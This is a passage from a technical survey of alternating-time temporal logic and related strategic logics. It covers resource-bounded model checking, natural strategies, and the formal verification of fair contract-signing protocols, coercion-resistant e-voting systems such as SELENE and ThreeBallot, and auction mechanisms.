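Model checking becomes much harder when agents can produce resources, for example by charging a battery or earning money. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) extends RB-ATL to such moves, giving the logic RB±ATL. In its example, restated here in terms of energy and permits, agent 1 can exchange one permit for two units of energy. It can then either spend five units to reach the goal or let agent 2 turn one unit back into a permit, which returns them to the starting state. Agent 1 needs three units of energy and one permit to reach the goal alone, but the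 two agents together need only the permit, because each round trip gains them one unit of energy. After three round trips they have three units and a permit, and one more exchange gives them the five units they need.

An algorithm that searches for such plans has to recognise useful loops. If a loop increases one resource and reduces none, the algorithm treats the supply of that resource as infinite, because the agents can repeat the loop as often as they need. When the goal is to reach a state, the algorithm abandons any loop that gains nothing. With a single resource, the amounts before and after a loop are always comparable, and polynomial memory is enough. If there are several resources, a loop may gain energy but lose permits, so the search has to continue. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues prove in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* that model checking for RB±ATL is 2EXPTIME-complete.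 Model checking takes at most exponential time if the number of resources is fixed.

Without the restrictions built into RB±ATL, letting actions produce resources makes model checking undecidable. Bulling and Farwer prove this with two-counter machines, which are programs that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether it is zero. Each counter can hold any non-negative whole number. These machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, so no algorithm can decide whether any given one halts.

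Two resources can stand for the two counters. Producing a unit adds 1 and consuming a unit subtracts 1. It is easy to check that a counter is *not* zero, by requiring a move that costs one unit. The difficulty is to check that it *is* zero, since no move becomes available only when a resource runs out. Bulling and Farwer solve this by adding a test move that costs one unit and leads to an error state, err. Whenever the simulated program assumes that a counter is zero, the agent should be unable to afford this move. For an agent that starts with nothing, the formula is

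⟨⟨1^0⟩⟩((¬⟨⟨1^↓⟩⟩X err) U halt).

It is true if and only if the machine halts, because the agent can then reach halt without ever having enough budget for an error. The construction needs only one agent.

RB±ATL avoids this result through three restrictions, each of which blocks a way of testing for zero:

- Nested operators get a fresh budget, so a formula cannot test what an agent has left.
- Only the coalition pays. Otherwise an opponent could keep a copy of the agent's resources and go to the error state whenever it could afford to.
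- Every agent has a free move. Without one, a path can end because the agents run out of resources, and definitions of ability that ignore such paths allow another test for zero.

The first restriction is a problem for the robot, whose requirement depends on how much battery remains. Alechina and colleagues therefore identify a "positive" fragment, which allows nested operators to use the remaining budget but excludes the formula used in the undecidability proof. The fragment can express the robot's requirement, and model checking for it is decidable if agents have a move that uses no resources.

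| Effect of moves on resources | Further conditions | Is model checking decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| consume only | none | yes |
| consume and produce | an upper limit on every stock | yes |
| consume and produce | the three restrictions of RB±ATL | yes |
| consume and produce | one resource, in a pool shared by all agents | yes |
| consume and produce | two or more resources in a shared pool | no |
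| consume and produce | none | no |

An upper limit on each stock helps because the model can then record the stocks in its states and still have finitely many states. *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources via Alternating Büchi Pushdown Systems* (Bulling and Nguyen, 2015) gives the results for shared pools. A shared pool of one resource acts as a single counter, which is not enough to simulate a two-counter machine. If agents hold their resources privately, model checking can be undecidable even with one kind of resource, because each agent's stock can act as a separate counter.

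Bulling and Nguyen let opponents draw on the shared resources first. In their example, a university department has $4,000 for travel to a conference. The dean can spend up to $2,000, two professors up to $1,000 each, and three lecturers $500 each. The lecturers cannot guarantee that they can all go, because the dean and professors might spend everything. If the professors join the lecturers' coalition and stay at home, the dean can spend at most $2,000, which leaves enough for the $1,500 the lecturers need.

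Another solution is to include a resource, such as time, that every move uses and no move produces, so that a finite amount of it limits the length of every plan. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simple algorithms for this case, including one for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall. Without such a resource, model checking for these agents is undecidable even in plain ATL.

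An engineer may also want to know how large a battery to install, without checking one size at a time. *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL* (Alechina, Demri and Logan, 2020) replaces the numbers in the budget with variables and computes all the values that make the formula true. With several resources, there may be more than one minimal budget, such as one with much energy and little money and another with the reverse. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is checking a given budget.

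### Budgets for systems that never stop

H will exhaust any fixed budget if the jams never end. For systems that run forever, a limit on the average cost may be more useful. A logic that Najib introduced in August 2026 gives each state a weight and extends the ATL* operator with a condition on the *mean payoff*, the long-run average of these weights. Suppose jam has weight −1 and all other states have weight 0. Then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩GF idle remains true even if we also require a mean payoff of at least −1/2, because H can reset each jam immediately, so that at most every second state is a jam.

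A mean payoff cannot replace a budget in a model of a battery, because it does not depend on any finite part of the path. An agent could use a thousand units of energy at the start without changing its average.

One strategy has to meet both the temporal goal and the condition on the average, which may be harder than meeting each with a separate strategy. Suppose served_a has weight 1 and every other state has weight 0. By always serving *a*, the two agents *a* and *b* can achieve an average of 1/2. They can also achieve 1/2 while serving *b* infinitely often, but only by serving *b* more and more rarely, for example after 1, 2, 4 and then 8 services to *a*, and so on. No strategy with finite memory can do this, because it would eventually repeat a fixed cycle that includes serving *b*. With finite memory, they can serve *a* 49 times for each service to *b*, which gives an average of 0.49,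 or 499 times, which gives 0.499. Najib proves that, in general, finite memory is enough for every average below the best that perfect recall can achieve. The memory required can grow in proportion to the denominator of the target average.

In Najib's warehouse, each delivery adds 4 to the score of the bay it serves, and each recovery from a blocked aisle or a failure to coordinate subtracts 1 from both scores. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, robots that alternate between the bays take six steps, including two recoveries, to make one delivery from each. Each bay gains 4 − 2 = 2 in those six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. Each delivery and its recovery add 2 to the combined score and take at least three steps, so the robots cannot guarantee both bays a higher average. Model checking with one average is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*. With several averages, it is still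 2EXPTIME-complete for finite memory, but its complexity for perfect recall is an open problem.

Obstruction logics give a player a budget, renewed every round, for removing an opponent's moves. In *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025), a defender may disable some of the transitions out of the current state, at a total cost of at most n, but must leave at least one. The attacker takes one of the remaining transitions, the disabled ones return, and the next round begins. If H could spend one unit to disable the transition from idle to jam, a budget of 1 per round would let H prevent all jams, which H cannot do on the original server. Cortes and colleagues apply the logic to attack graphs, which show the steps an intruder can take through a computer system. The defender blocks a step by reconfiguring part of the system, and the cost reflects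 the disruption to its services. Their version also includes real-time deadlines, and its model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a standard timed logic without obstruction.

### Strategies short enough to follow

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano proposed *natural strategies* as a model of what people can carry out. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent applies the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is ⊤, so some rule always applies. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020), which applies the idea to voters, measures a strategy's size by counting the symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses. The size of a joint strategy is the sum of the sizes of its members' strategies.

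*a* can prevent jams on the server with the single rule "⊤: wait", which has size 1. Taking turns requires more. Suppose a display shows last_b whenever the server has served *b* more recently than *a*. The two agents could use these lists:

| Agent | Rules, in order | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | idle ∧ last_b: request; ⊤: wait | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| *b* | last_b: wait; idle: request; ⊤: wait | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

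If the display starts blank, *b* goes first, and then they alternate. The joint strategy has size 7. If *b*'s list were "idle ∧ ¬last_b: request; ⊤: wait", *b* would behave the same way, but the list would have 5 symbols instead of 3. The size therefore depends on how the strategy is written and on which facts are basic propositions in the model. Without the display, the agents would need rules with conditions on the history. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) writes these conditions as regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence of states.

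NatATL adds a size limit k to the ATL operator, as *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) explains. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ is true if A has a natural strategy of size at most k that guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. In NatATL*, which extends NatATL to ATL* goals, ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩^≤7(GF served_a ∧ GF served_b) is true in idle.

A short list of rules can cover a huge number of situations, because a rule that mentions two variables applies whatever the values of the others. But finding the right list is difficult. With ten propositions and the symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⊤, there are about 105 million strings of 7 symbols and about 10^16 strings of 14. Most are not meaningful conditions, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with the size bound k. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies this search as the practical bottleneck in NatATL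 model checking.

If H has a strategy of size 5 for keeping the server available, a human operator can probably learn it. But as with limits on memory, showing that an attacker has no successful strategy of a given size is weak evidence of security, because the attacker can write a program that follows a much longer one. Showing that an attacker can't succeed within a given budget is also weak evidence, unless the defender knows how much the attacker can spend.

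In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) combine a limit k on strategy size and a budget b that agents cannot refill in the same operator. They also replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. "Always safe" takes the lowest degree of safety on a path, so a path with degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.6. A coalition's value is the best that any strategy within both limits achieves on its worst path. The 0.6 means that the least safe state on the path is moderately safe, not that the agents have a 60% chance of staying safe.

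One of their formulas expresses how well a carrier and a drone on a rescue mission can reach a safe zone without an adversary coming too close to the carrier, when k is 2 and they have 5 units of energy. Aruta and colleagues implemented the method in VITAMIN, an open-source model checker. Checking takes polynomial time when k and b are fixed. When they are part of the input, it is P^NP-complete, the same as for ATL with memoryless agents that have partial information. If the rules can refer to the history, checking needs at most polynomial memory.

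## Can these logics state that a vote or a contract is secure?

When two people sign a contract over a network, neither wants to sign first, because the other could keep the signature and send nothing back. A signing protocol should be fair to both of them. Fairness for Alice means that Bob cannot obtain her signature unless she can obtain his. If has_B means that Bob has Alice's signature and has_A means that Alice has Bob's, the ATL formula is

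¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F(has_B ∧ ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F has_A).

Alice makes only the moves the protocol allows, but Bob may also cheat. Bob has no strategy for reaching a state in which he has Alice's signature and she has no way left to get his.

Kremer and Raskin (2003), in *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, applied this idea to protocols that exchange a message for a receipt, so that neither side can later deny having taken part. Using the model checker Mocha, they found flaws in three published protocols. Kremer had helped design one of the three, and a repaired version of it passed. Kremer and Raskin (2002), in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, had already checked two contract-signing protocols in the same way.

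### Rival definitions of fairness

Researchers have written fairness for Alice in several ways. In the table, stop_A means that Alice has finished the protocol.

| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Strong | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(has_B → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F has_A) |
| Strategic | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(has_B → ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F has_A) |
| Non-enforced | ¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F(has_B ∧ ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F has_A) |
| Invariant | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(stop_A → (has_B → has_A)) |

If the protocol lets Alice quit just after Bob receives her signature, it can still satisfy non-enforced fairness, because Bob cannot make her quit. But it fails strategic fairness, because she might quit by mistake. Which definition is right depends on how careful we expect Alice to be.

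All four are true of a protocol in which nobody ever sends anything, so we also need ⟨⟨Alice,Bob⟩⟩F(has_A ∧ has_B), which means that the two can complete the exchange if they cooperate. But adding this to non-enforced fairness is not enough. Suppose Alice can either send her signature first or walk away. Walking away is safe and sending can lead to a signed contract, so both formulas are true, yet she has no strategy that is safe and can also produce a contract. Strategy logic can require a single strategy for both. If only Alice and Bob have choices, the formula is

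∃x [∀z (Alice,x)(Bob,z) G(has_B → F has_A) ∧ ∃y (Alice,x)(Bob,y) F(has_A ∧ has_B)].

Mocha assumes full sight, so a protocol that passes its fairness test may still be unfair to someone who cannot see the other side's messages. For example, if Alice can get Bob's signature only by sending a digit that he has kept secret, she is in the same position as the robber at the safe, yet the protocol counts as fair. The assumption can also exaggerate what Bob can do.

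### More signers, and a proof that someone must be trusted

The simplest fair protocol has a trusted third party that collects all the signatures and then distributes them. This party becomes a bottleneck, so "optimistic" protocols call on it only when something goes wrong. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, used Mocha to check two such protocols for more than two signers. They found no errors in Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol, but in Garay and MacKenzie's, fairness failed with four signers. Three dishonest signers could reach a state where one of them had the honest signer's signature and the honest signer had finished with nothing. Two dishonest signers could leave one honest signer with a contract and the other without.

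The weak point was how the trusted party revises its decisions. It may tell one signer that the contract is cancelled, then learn that this signer was cheating and that it must enforce the contract after all. Chadha and colleagues redesigned this part, and Mocha found no fault in the new version.

They mostly checked invariant fairness because Mocha can produce a single faulty run to explain why an invariant fails, which it generally cannot do for an ATL formula. Invariant fairness is weaker than strategic fairness, but the two are equivalent if Alice always has a strategy for ending her part in the protocol, as she did in their models.

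Contract protocols can also be open to abuse. Suppose Alice wants to sell her house to Charlie, but starts signing a contract with Bob. She reaches a point where ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F signed and ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F aborted are both true, so she can force either outcome. If she can prove to Charlie that Bob is taking part, she can use Bob's offer to push up the price. Chadha and colleagues cite a theorem that no two-signer protocol can prevent this power if one signer prefers to wait before contacting the trusted party, so a protocol can only prevent the other signer from *proving* that they have it.

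Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that a fair contract-signing protocol needs a trusted party. If messages travel one at a time, some message must be the first to give its recipient a usable signature, and the recipient can then stop, leaving the sender without one. Schewe and Finkbeiner point out in *Satisfiability and Finite Model Property for the Alternating-Time µ-Calculus* that a computer can prove this result by satisfiability checking, which shows that the requirements for a protocol without a third party contradict one another. They mention this application but do not work it through. Schewe adds in _ATL* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-Complete_ that the proof needs other standard requirements besides fairness. Fairness alone can be satisfied by a game structure in which both signatures change hands in a single step if both agents choose "sign", and neither does if only one agent chooses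 it. That structure is fair only because its transition function does what a trusted party would do.

### What a voter should be able to do, and a coercer should not

In elections, the important abilities are mostly abilities to find something out. A voter should be able to check that the system counted her vote:

⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(K_v counted ∨ K_v ¬counted).

Without the knowledge operator, ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F counted would mean that the voter can get her vote counted, not that she can find out whether it was. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* replaces the knowledge operators with the outcome of a concrete check, ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(check_ok ∨ check_fail), and warns against using ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(check_ok ∨ error) instead. If a voter can report an error whenever she likes, that formula is true even if she can't check anything. A separate formula, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(check_fail → ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F error), requires that she can report an error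 when the check fails.

A coercer, c, should *not* be able to find out whether the voter obeyed. If the coercer demands a vote for candidate 1, we can write

¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(end ∧ (¬voted_1 → K_c ¬voted_1)).

The strategies have to be uniform. Otherwise a coercer's strategy could depend on the secret vote, so the coercer could punish exactly the voters who disobeyed.

Receipt-freeness is the related requirement that a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to, for example because somebody has offered to pay her. She therefore joins the coercer's coalition. The same study proposes two formulas, for each candidate i:

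1. ¬⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩G(end → (K_c voted_i ∨ K_c ¬voted_i))
2. ¬⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩G((end ∧ ¬voted_i) → K_c ¬voted_i)

Formula 2 is meant for a coercer who only wants to detect disobedience. But it is false in any system that lets people vote for i, because the coalition can have the voter do so, and the condition about disobedience then never applies. Removing v from the coalition fixes this problem, but the formula then describes coercion and no longer covers the sale of votes.

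Definitions also differ in who needs a strategy. A definition can require that the coercer has no winning strategy, that the voter has a reply to each of the coercer's strategies, or that the voter has one strategy that works against all of them. As in matching pennies, these requirements are not equivalent, so a claim that a voting system is "coercion-resistant" can mean different things depending on which formula was checked.

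### SELENE: when nobody voted as the coercer demanded

SELENE is a voting protocol that publishes every vote in plain text next to a tracking number. Voters learn their own numbers only afterwards, and can then check their votes. A coerced voter can ask for a false number that points to a vote matching the coercer's demand.

Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, in *Model Checking the SELENE E-Voting Protocol in Multi-Agent Logics*, modelled the voters, one coercer, the system that issues false numbers, and an environment that keeps time. The coercer demands votes for candidate 1 and sees whatever numbers the voters reveal. They ask two questions about a group of voters under pressure. The first, "notice", is whether the coercer can guarantee finding out that at least one voter disobeyed if they all do. The second, "identify", is whether the coercer can guarantee identifying a voter who disobeyed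 if any of them do.

| Voters | Candidates | Most voters the coercer can approach | States | Notice | Identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 22,365 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 331,441 | undecided | no |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 596,577 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 281,968 | undecided | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 146,001 | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | out of memory | – | – |

(The models with three and four voters have shorter deadlines, which reduces the number of states.)

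These answers come from an approximate method that checks two conditions, one easier to satisfy than the real one and one harder. If the easier condition fails, the answer is no, and if the harder one holds, the answer is yes. Otherwise the method gives no answer. It never took much more than a minute on the models in the table, while the exact model checker MCMAS exceeded two hours on all of them. MCMAS finished on two smaller models, one with 427 states and one with 16,777.

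The answers for a single candidate are of little use because voters have nobody else to vote for. With two voters and two candidates, the coercer can demand that both vote for candidate 1. If both disobey, the published list has no vote for candidate 1, so there is no false number to hand out and the coercer knows that both disobeyed.

A "no" means only that the coercer has no strategy that always works, so Jamroga and colleagues also counted how often the coercer can identify a disobedient voter once the votes are public. With two voters, they confirmed this in 25% of cases for two candidates and 44% for three, and the true figures could be higher. These shares match the fraction of vote combinations in which nobody chose candidate 1 (1/4 for two candidates and 4/9 for three). If that fully explains them, the danger shrinks quickly as the electorate grows. With 20 voters and two candidates,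 only about one combination in a million has no vote for candidate 1. But real votes are not spread evenly, so an unpopular candidate may well get no votes at a small polling station.

The result also limits what voters can hide. If ten people split five to five, there are 252 ways to assign the votes to the voters. If they split nine to one, there are 10, and if they all agree, there is only one.

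In *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues later built a more detailed SELENE model with adjustable numbers of voters and coercers. They call the earlier model "extremely simple" and acknowledge that the new one still does not fully represent a real election.

### ThreeBallot: replacing a model with a smaller one

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed ThreeBallot, a voting system that uses no cryptography. Each voter fills in three ballots, marking the preferred candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. All three go into the count, and the voter takes home a copy of one, which doesn't reveal the vote on its own.

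In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting Protocol*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) wanted to check the protocol on a smaller model without changing the answer. A *bisimulation* justifies using the smaller model. It pairs the states of the two models so that paired states have the same basic propositions and give coalitions matching powers.

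In the shared server, for example, we can merge served_a and served_b into one state, "served", if we care only about idle and jam. Both lead to idle in one step, and the agents' choices in idle remain the same. The three-state model then satisfies the same ATL* formulas about idle and jam as the original four-state model.

Under imperfect information, strategies must be uniform, so a bisimulation has to match moves across whole groups of states that look the same to an agent, rather than one state at a time. Belardinelli and colleagues report that the bisimulation in their earlier conference paper was too weak to preserve the truth even of ATL formulas. The corrected version preserves the truth of all ATL* formulas, under both the objective and the subjective reading.

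For ThreeBallot, they built two smaller models and proved them equivalent to the original. MCMAS could then handle five voters with two candidates, or three voters with four candidates. These are still very small elections, but an earlier analysis with a different method had reached only three voters and two candidates.

### How much work is it to check a vote?

A check protects an election only if people carry it out. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* therefore measures, as NatATL does, the size of the strategy a voter needs. It studies vVote, a system used in the 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia. The ballot lists the candidates in random order. The voter destroys the list and keeps a receipt showing her marks, which she can later compare with a public website.

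| Voter's task | Size of strategy |
|---|---|
| reach the final check and learn its result | 12 |
| finish the whole procedure | 15 |
| also carry out two optional checks | 21 |
| compare serial number and preferences, as two actions | 17 |
| compare them symbol by symbol | 29 |

The last two rows describe the same comparison in different detail, so the numbers can only be compared between equally detailed models. Size also doesn't measure how long a strategy takes to carry out. Comparing a serial number of n symbols and a list of m preferences takes 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) steps, or 47 for ten symbols and eight candidates, while the strategy still has size 29.

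The researchers wrote the strategies by hand and used the model checker UPPAAL to confirm within seconds that they work. The check shows that 12 is enough for the first task, but not that it is the minimum.

They also wrote strategies for a coercer. The strategy of infecting a voting machine and replacing a vote has size 6, half the size of the voter's simplest check. But in the model, "infect" is a single move that is always available, so the size reflects the effort of remembering the plan but not the difficulty of breaking into the machine.

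### Being forced to vote

Most work on coercion concerns *how* people vote, or attempts to keep them from voting. In *“You Shall Not Abstain!” A Formal Study of Forced Participation*, Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues (2024) study people being forced to vote. Such coercion can stop them from boycotting a vote, for example a referendum that is valid only if enough people take part. The researchers find that resistance to forced participation is partly symmetrical to resistance to forced abstention, and that a system can have either one without the other.

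Suppose polling stations give every voter a slip that proves attendance. Someone who orders you to vote can demand to see the slip, but it doesn't help someone who forbids you to vote, because you can vote and throw it away. If voters could instead prove abstention by handing over an unused ballot paper, someone who forbids you to vote could demand the paper, but it wouldn't help someone who orders you to vote.

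The slip also shows a weakness in formulas about what the coercer knows. If you boycott the vote and have no slip, the coercer doesn't *know* that you stayed away, since you might have lost the slip, but can punish you anyway. In the vVote study, one of the coercer's strategies is to punish voters who refuse to show their vote as well as those who show the wrong one. A better requirement is that a voter can disobey and still appear to comply, which is how Belardinelli and colleagues describe coercion-resistance.

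### What the models leave out

The main objection to all these election studies is that they cover only a few voters and assume perfect cryptography. In the SELENE models, the coercer has no way to intercept, alter or resend a message, so checking these models would not reveal a flaw in the encrypted messages.

Protocol provers such as Tamarin and ProVerif are designed to find flaws of this kind. They usually assume a "Dolev-Yao" attacker, who controls the whole network and can take apart and recombine messages, but cannot decrypt anything without the key. These tools therefore idealise encryption too, and would miss a mathematical weakness in a cipher. Their advantage is that they follow every message and can often prove a property for any number of participants and runs. According to *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* (Kim, Jamroga and Ryan, 2022), Tamarin checks temporal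 properties written in first-order logic, and ProVerif checks secrecy, authentication and the equivalence of two processes.

Neither tool has an operator for "this agent has a strategy". To check the secrecy of votes, researchers typically compare two elections in which two voters have swapped votes, and prove that the attacker cannot tell them apart. The swap leaves the result unchanged, so this test does not cover attacks that use what the result reveals, such as the coercer's successful attack in the small SELENE models.

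Strategic properties are also hard to check in models that include people's mistakes. Kim and colleagues modelled the postal vote in Poland's 2020 presidential election, including voters who forget to sign a form or seal an envelope, and offices that send out ballots without a valid stamp. They mostly had to check properties of single runs instead of strategic ones, and even the single-run properties became hard to check as the model grew. Removing detail from the model's variables let them check more complex cases.

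Strategic logics can include a Dolev-Yao attacker, at least for contract signing. Kähler, Küsters and Truderung studied the infinite game structures that arise when such an attacker can construct any message. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the protocol, model checking is still decidable, and NEXP-complete, for a large class of strategic formulas. The class includes all the properties that Kremer and Raskin had formulated for contract signing and non-repudiation.

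## Can the rules of an auction be checked, or derived, from such formulas?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules, such as those of an election or an auction, so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce the outcome the designer wants. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. Choosing one is difficult mainly because the designer doesn't know how much each participant wants what is on offer, and participants may have reasons to lie about it.

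Suppose H stops taking requests for the shared server and auctions the next hour of service. Agents *a* and *b* each value the hour at 1, 2 or 3 euros, and neither knows the other's valuation. Each submits one bid of 1, 2 or 3 euros. The higher bid wins, and *a* wins ties. In a *first-price* auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a *second-price* auction it pays the other agent's bid. An agent's *utility* is its valuation minus its payment if it wins, and 0 if it loses.

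ATL can express that *a* has a strategy that guarantees a win, and this is true because *a* can bid 3. But *a* might then pay 3 euros for something worth 1. H would rather know whether an honest bid is always at least as good for *a* as any other bid. Expressing that requires numbers and a way to compare two strategies for *a* against the same strategy for *b*. In a 2003 manifesto, Pauly and Wooldridge proposed ATL as a logic for mechanism design and tried it on two voting examples. They concluded that such logics did not yet represent preferences, strategies and equilibria adequately.

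### Formulas with numerical values

Strategy logic can compare strategies. In its quantitative extension, SL[F], each formula has a value between 0 and 1 (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2021, *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviors*). The F stands for a set of functions, such as subtraction or averages, that formulas may use. ∃x takes the highest value that any strategy x can achieve, and ∀x takes the lowest. "Eventually" takes the highest value along a path. SL[F] cannot add up payoffs over an endless path, so it cannot express the mean payoffs discussed earlier, but this doesn't matter for an auction that ends.

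*Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) adapted the logic to auctions. Its formulas take values from −1 (false) to 1 (true), which allows negative payments, and it adds knowledge operators and uniform strategies. It models a mechanism as a concurrent game structure with one starting state for each combination of valuations, so the server auction has nine starting states. Each agent knows its own valuation, and every path reaches a final state.

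We divide all amounts in euros by 3 to fit the scale. Let u_a be *a*'s utility, and let end be 1 in final states and −1 elsewhere. "And" (∧) takes the lower of two values, so end ∧ u_a is −1 in every state before the end. F(end ∧ u_a) is therefore *a*'s utility at the end of the auction.

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent, meaning that no other strategy ever does better, whatever the others do. For *a*, with h as the honest strategy, the condition is

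∀y ∀z [ (a,y)(b,z) F(end ∧ u_a) ≤ (a,h)(b,z) F(end ∧ u_a) ].

The comparison ≤ has the value 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. Because ∀ takes the lowest value, the whole formula has the value −1 if *a* gains by lying in even one case.

### Checking the server auction

The table gives *a*'s utility in euros if its valuation is 2. The three numbers in each cell are for bids of 1, 2 and 3 by *b*.

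| *a* bids | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 (honest) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

In the second-price auction, each number in the honest row is at least as high as the numbers above and below it. A full check takes 36 comparisons, covering two agents, three valuations, three bids by the other agent and two dishonest bids. Honest bidding never does worse in any of them, so the formula has the value 1 for both agents.

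In the first-price auction, honesty fails only 5 of the 36 comparisons, but a single failure means it is not always the best strategy. In the first column, for example, where *b* bids 1, an honest *a* pays 2 euros for an hour worth 2, whereas a bid of 1 would also win and leave *a* with a gain of 1.

The logic can also measure the most that an agent can gain by lying, if we replace ≤ with subtraction and take the highest value. This is 0 in the second-price auction and 2 euros in the first-price auction, where *a* might value the hour at 3 euros and win it with a bid of 1. Bouyer and colleagues use the same idea to measure how far a choice of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium.

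### Other properties, and the choice of equilibrium

Maubert and colleagues express several other standard requirements as conditions on the final state:

| Property | Condition φ |
|---|---|
| Individual rationality: nobody loses by taking part | 0 ≤ u_a ∧ 0 ≤ u_b |
| Weak budget balance: the mechanism needs no subsidy | 0 ≤ pay_a + pay_b |
| Strong budget balance: payments cancel out | 0 = pay_a + pay_b |
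| Efficiency: the outcome has the highest total value | val_a + val_b = best |

Here pay_a is *a*'s payment, val_a is the value to *a* of what it receives, and best is the highest total that any allocation could achieve. With honest bids, the second-price auction meets every condition except strong budget balance, which fails because the money goes to H.

The designer wants these conditions to hold when the agents play an equilibrium. Apart from a clause that fixes the intended outcome, the formula is

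∃x ∃y [ NE(x,y) ∧ (a,x)(b,y) F(end ∧ φ) ],

where NE(x,y) means that x and y form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only one good equilibrium, like the E-Nash question in rational verification. Suppose the hour is worth 1 euro to *a* and 3 to *b*, but *a* bids 3 and *b* bids 1. Then *a* wins and pays 1, and neither agent can gain by changing its own bid. The outcome has a total value of 1 instead of 3, yet the second-price auction passes the efficiency check because honest bidding is also an equilibrium. To exclude bad equilibria, the formula needs ∀x ∀y and "if NE(x,y), then". The second-price auction fails this stricter check.

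The knowledge operator K_a is useful for questions about revenue. It takes the lowest value of a formula over all states that *a* considers possible. If v_a and v_b are the two agents' valuations, K_a max(v_a, v_b) is therefore the highest valuation that *a* is sure somebody has. Chen and Micali use the second-highest of these values across the agents as a benchmark for revenue. If *a* values the hour at 1 but knows that *b* values it at 3, both agents are sure that somebody values it at 3, so the benchmark is 3. The second-price auction with honest bids earns only 1. Chen and Micali designed a mechanism whose revenue in equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the benchmark, and Maubert and colleagues show how to state this guarantee as a formula, including for auctions with several rounds.

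Checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete if strategies are memoryless, there are finitely many valuations, and the functions in the formula need only polynomial memory. With perfect recall and private valuations, the problem is undecidable in general. Memoryless strategies suit a sealed-bid auction, or one in which only the current price matters, but not a series of auctions in which bidders learn from earlier rounds. The number of starting states can also be a problem, since ten bidders with 100 possible valuations each give 10^20 combinations.

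### Bidders who have to guess

The equilibrium formula is evaluated for one combination of valuations at a time, so its strategies can suit that combination even though no bidder knows all of it. Economists usually assume that bidders know how likely each valuation is. In *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2023) express this assumption in probabilistic strategy logic. They distinguish an agent's expected utility before anyone knows any valuation (*ex ante*), when the agent knows only its own (*interim*), and when all valuations are known (*ex post*). In a *Bayesian-Nash equilibrium*, no agent can raise its interim expected utility by changing its own strategy.

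Suppose all three valuations are equally likely in the first-price server auction. In one Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, *a* always bids 1, and *b* bids 2 if its valuation is 3 and otherwise bids 1. If *a*'s valuation is 3, a bid of 1 wins with probability 2/3 and gains 2 euros, for an expected utility of 4/3. A bid of 2 always wins but gains only 1 euro. If *a* knew that *b*'s valuation was also 3, it would prefer to bid 2, so these strategies are not an ex post equilibrium.

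Mittelmann and colleagues also write formulas for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which means that honesty is the best strategy on average if the others are honest, and for interim individual rationality, which means that an agent that knows its own valuation does not expect to lose by taking part. In the dAGVA mechanism, named after d'Aspremont, Gérard-Varet and Arrow, payments depend on the expected effect of an agent's report on the others. This mechanism has the first property but not the second.

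Another example is the "buy-it-now or take-a-chance" auction, whose rules include randomness. A bidder may take the item at a high fixed price. If nobody does, the winner is drawn at random from the h highest bidders and pays the next bid below theirs, or the reserve price if that is higher. In equilibrium, bidders whose valuation is above a threshold buy now, because they have more to lose from an unlucky draw.

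Strategies again have to be memoryless to keep model checking decidable. Even then, model checking may need memory that is triply exponential in the length of the formula and exponential in the size of the system.

### Deriving the rules

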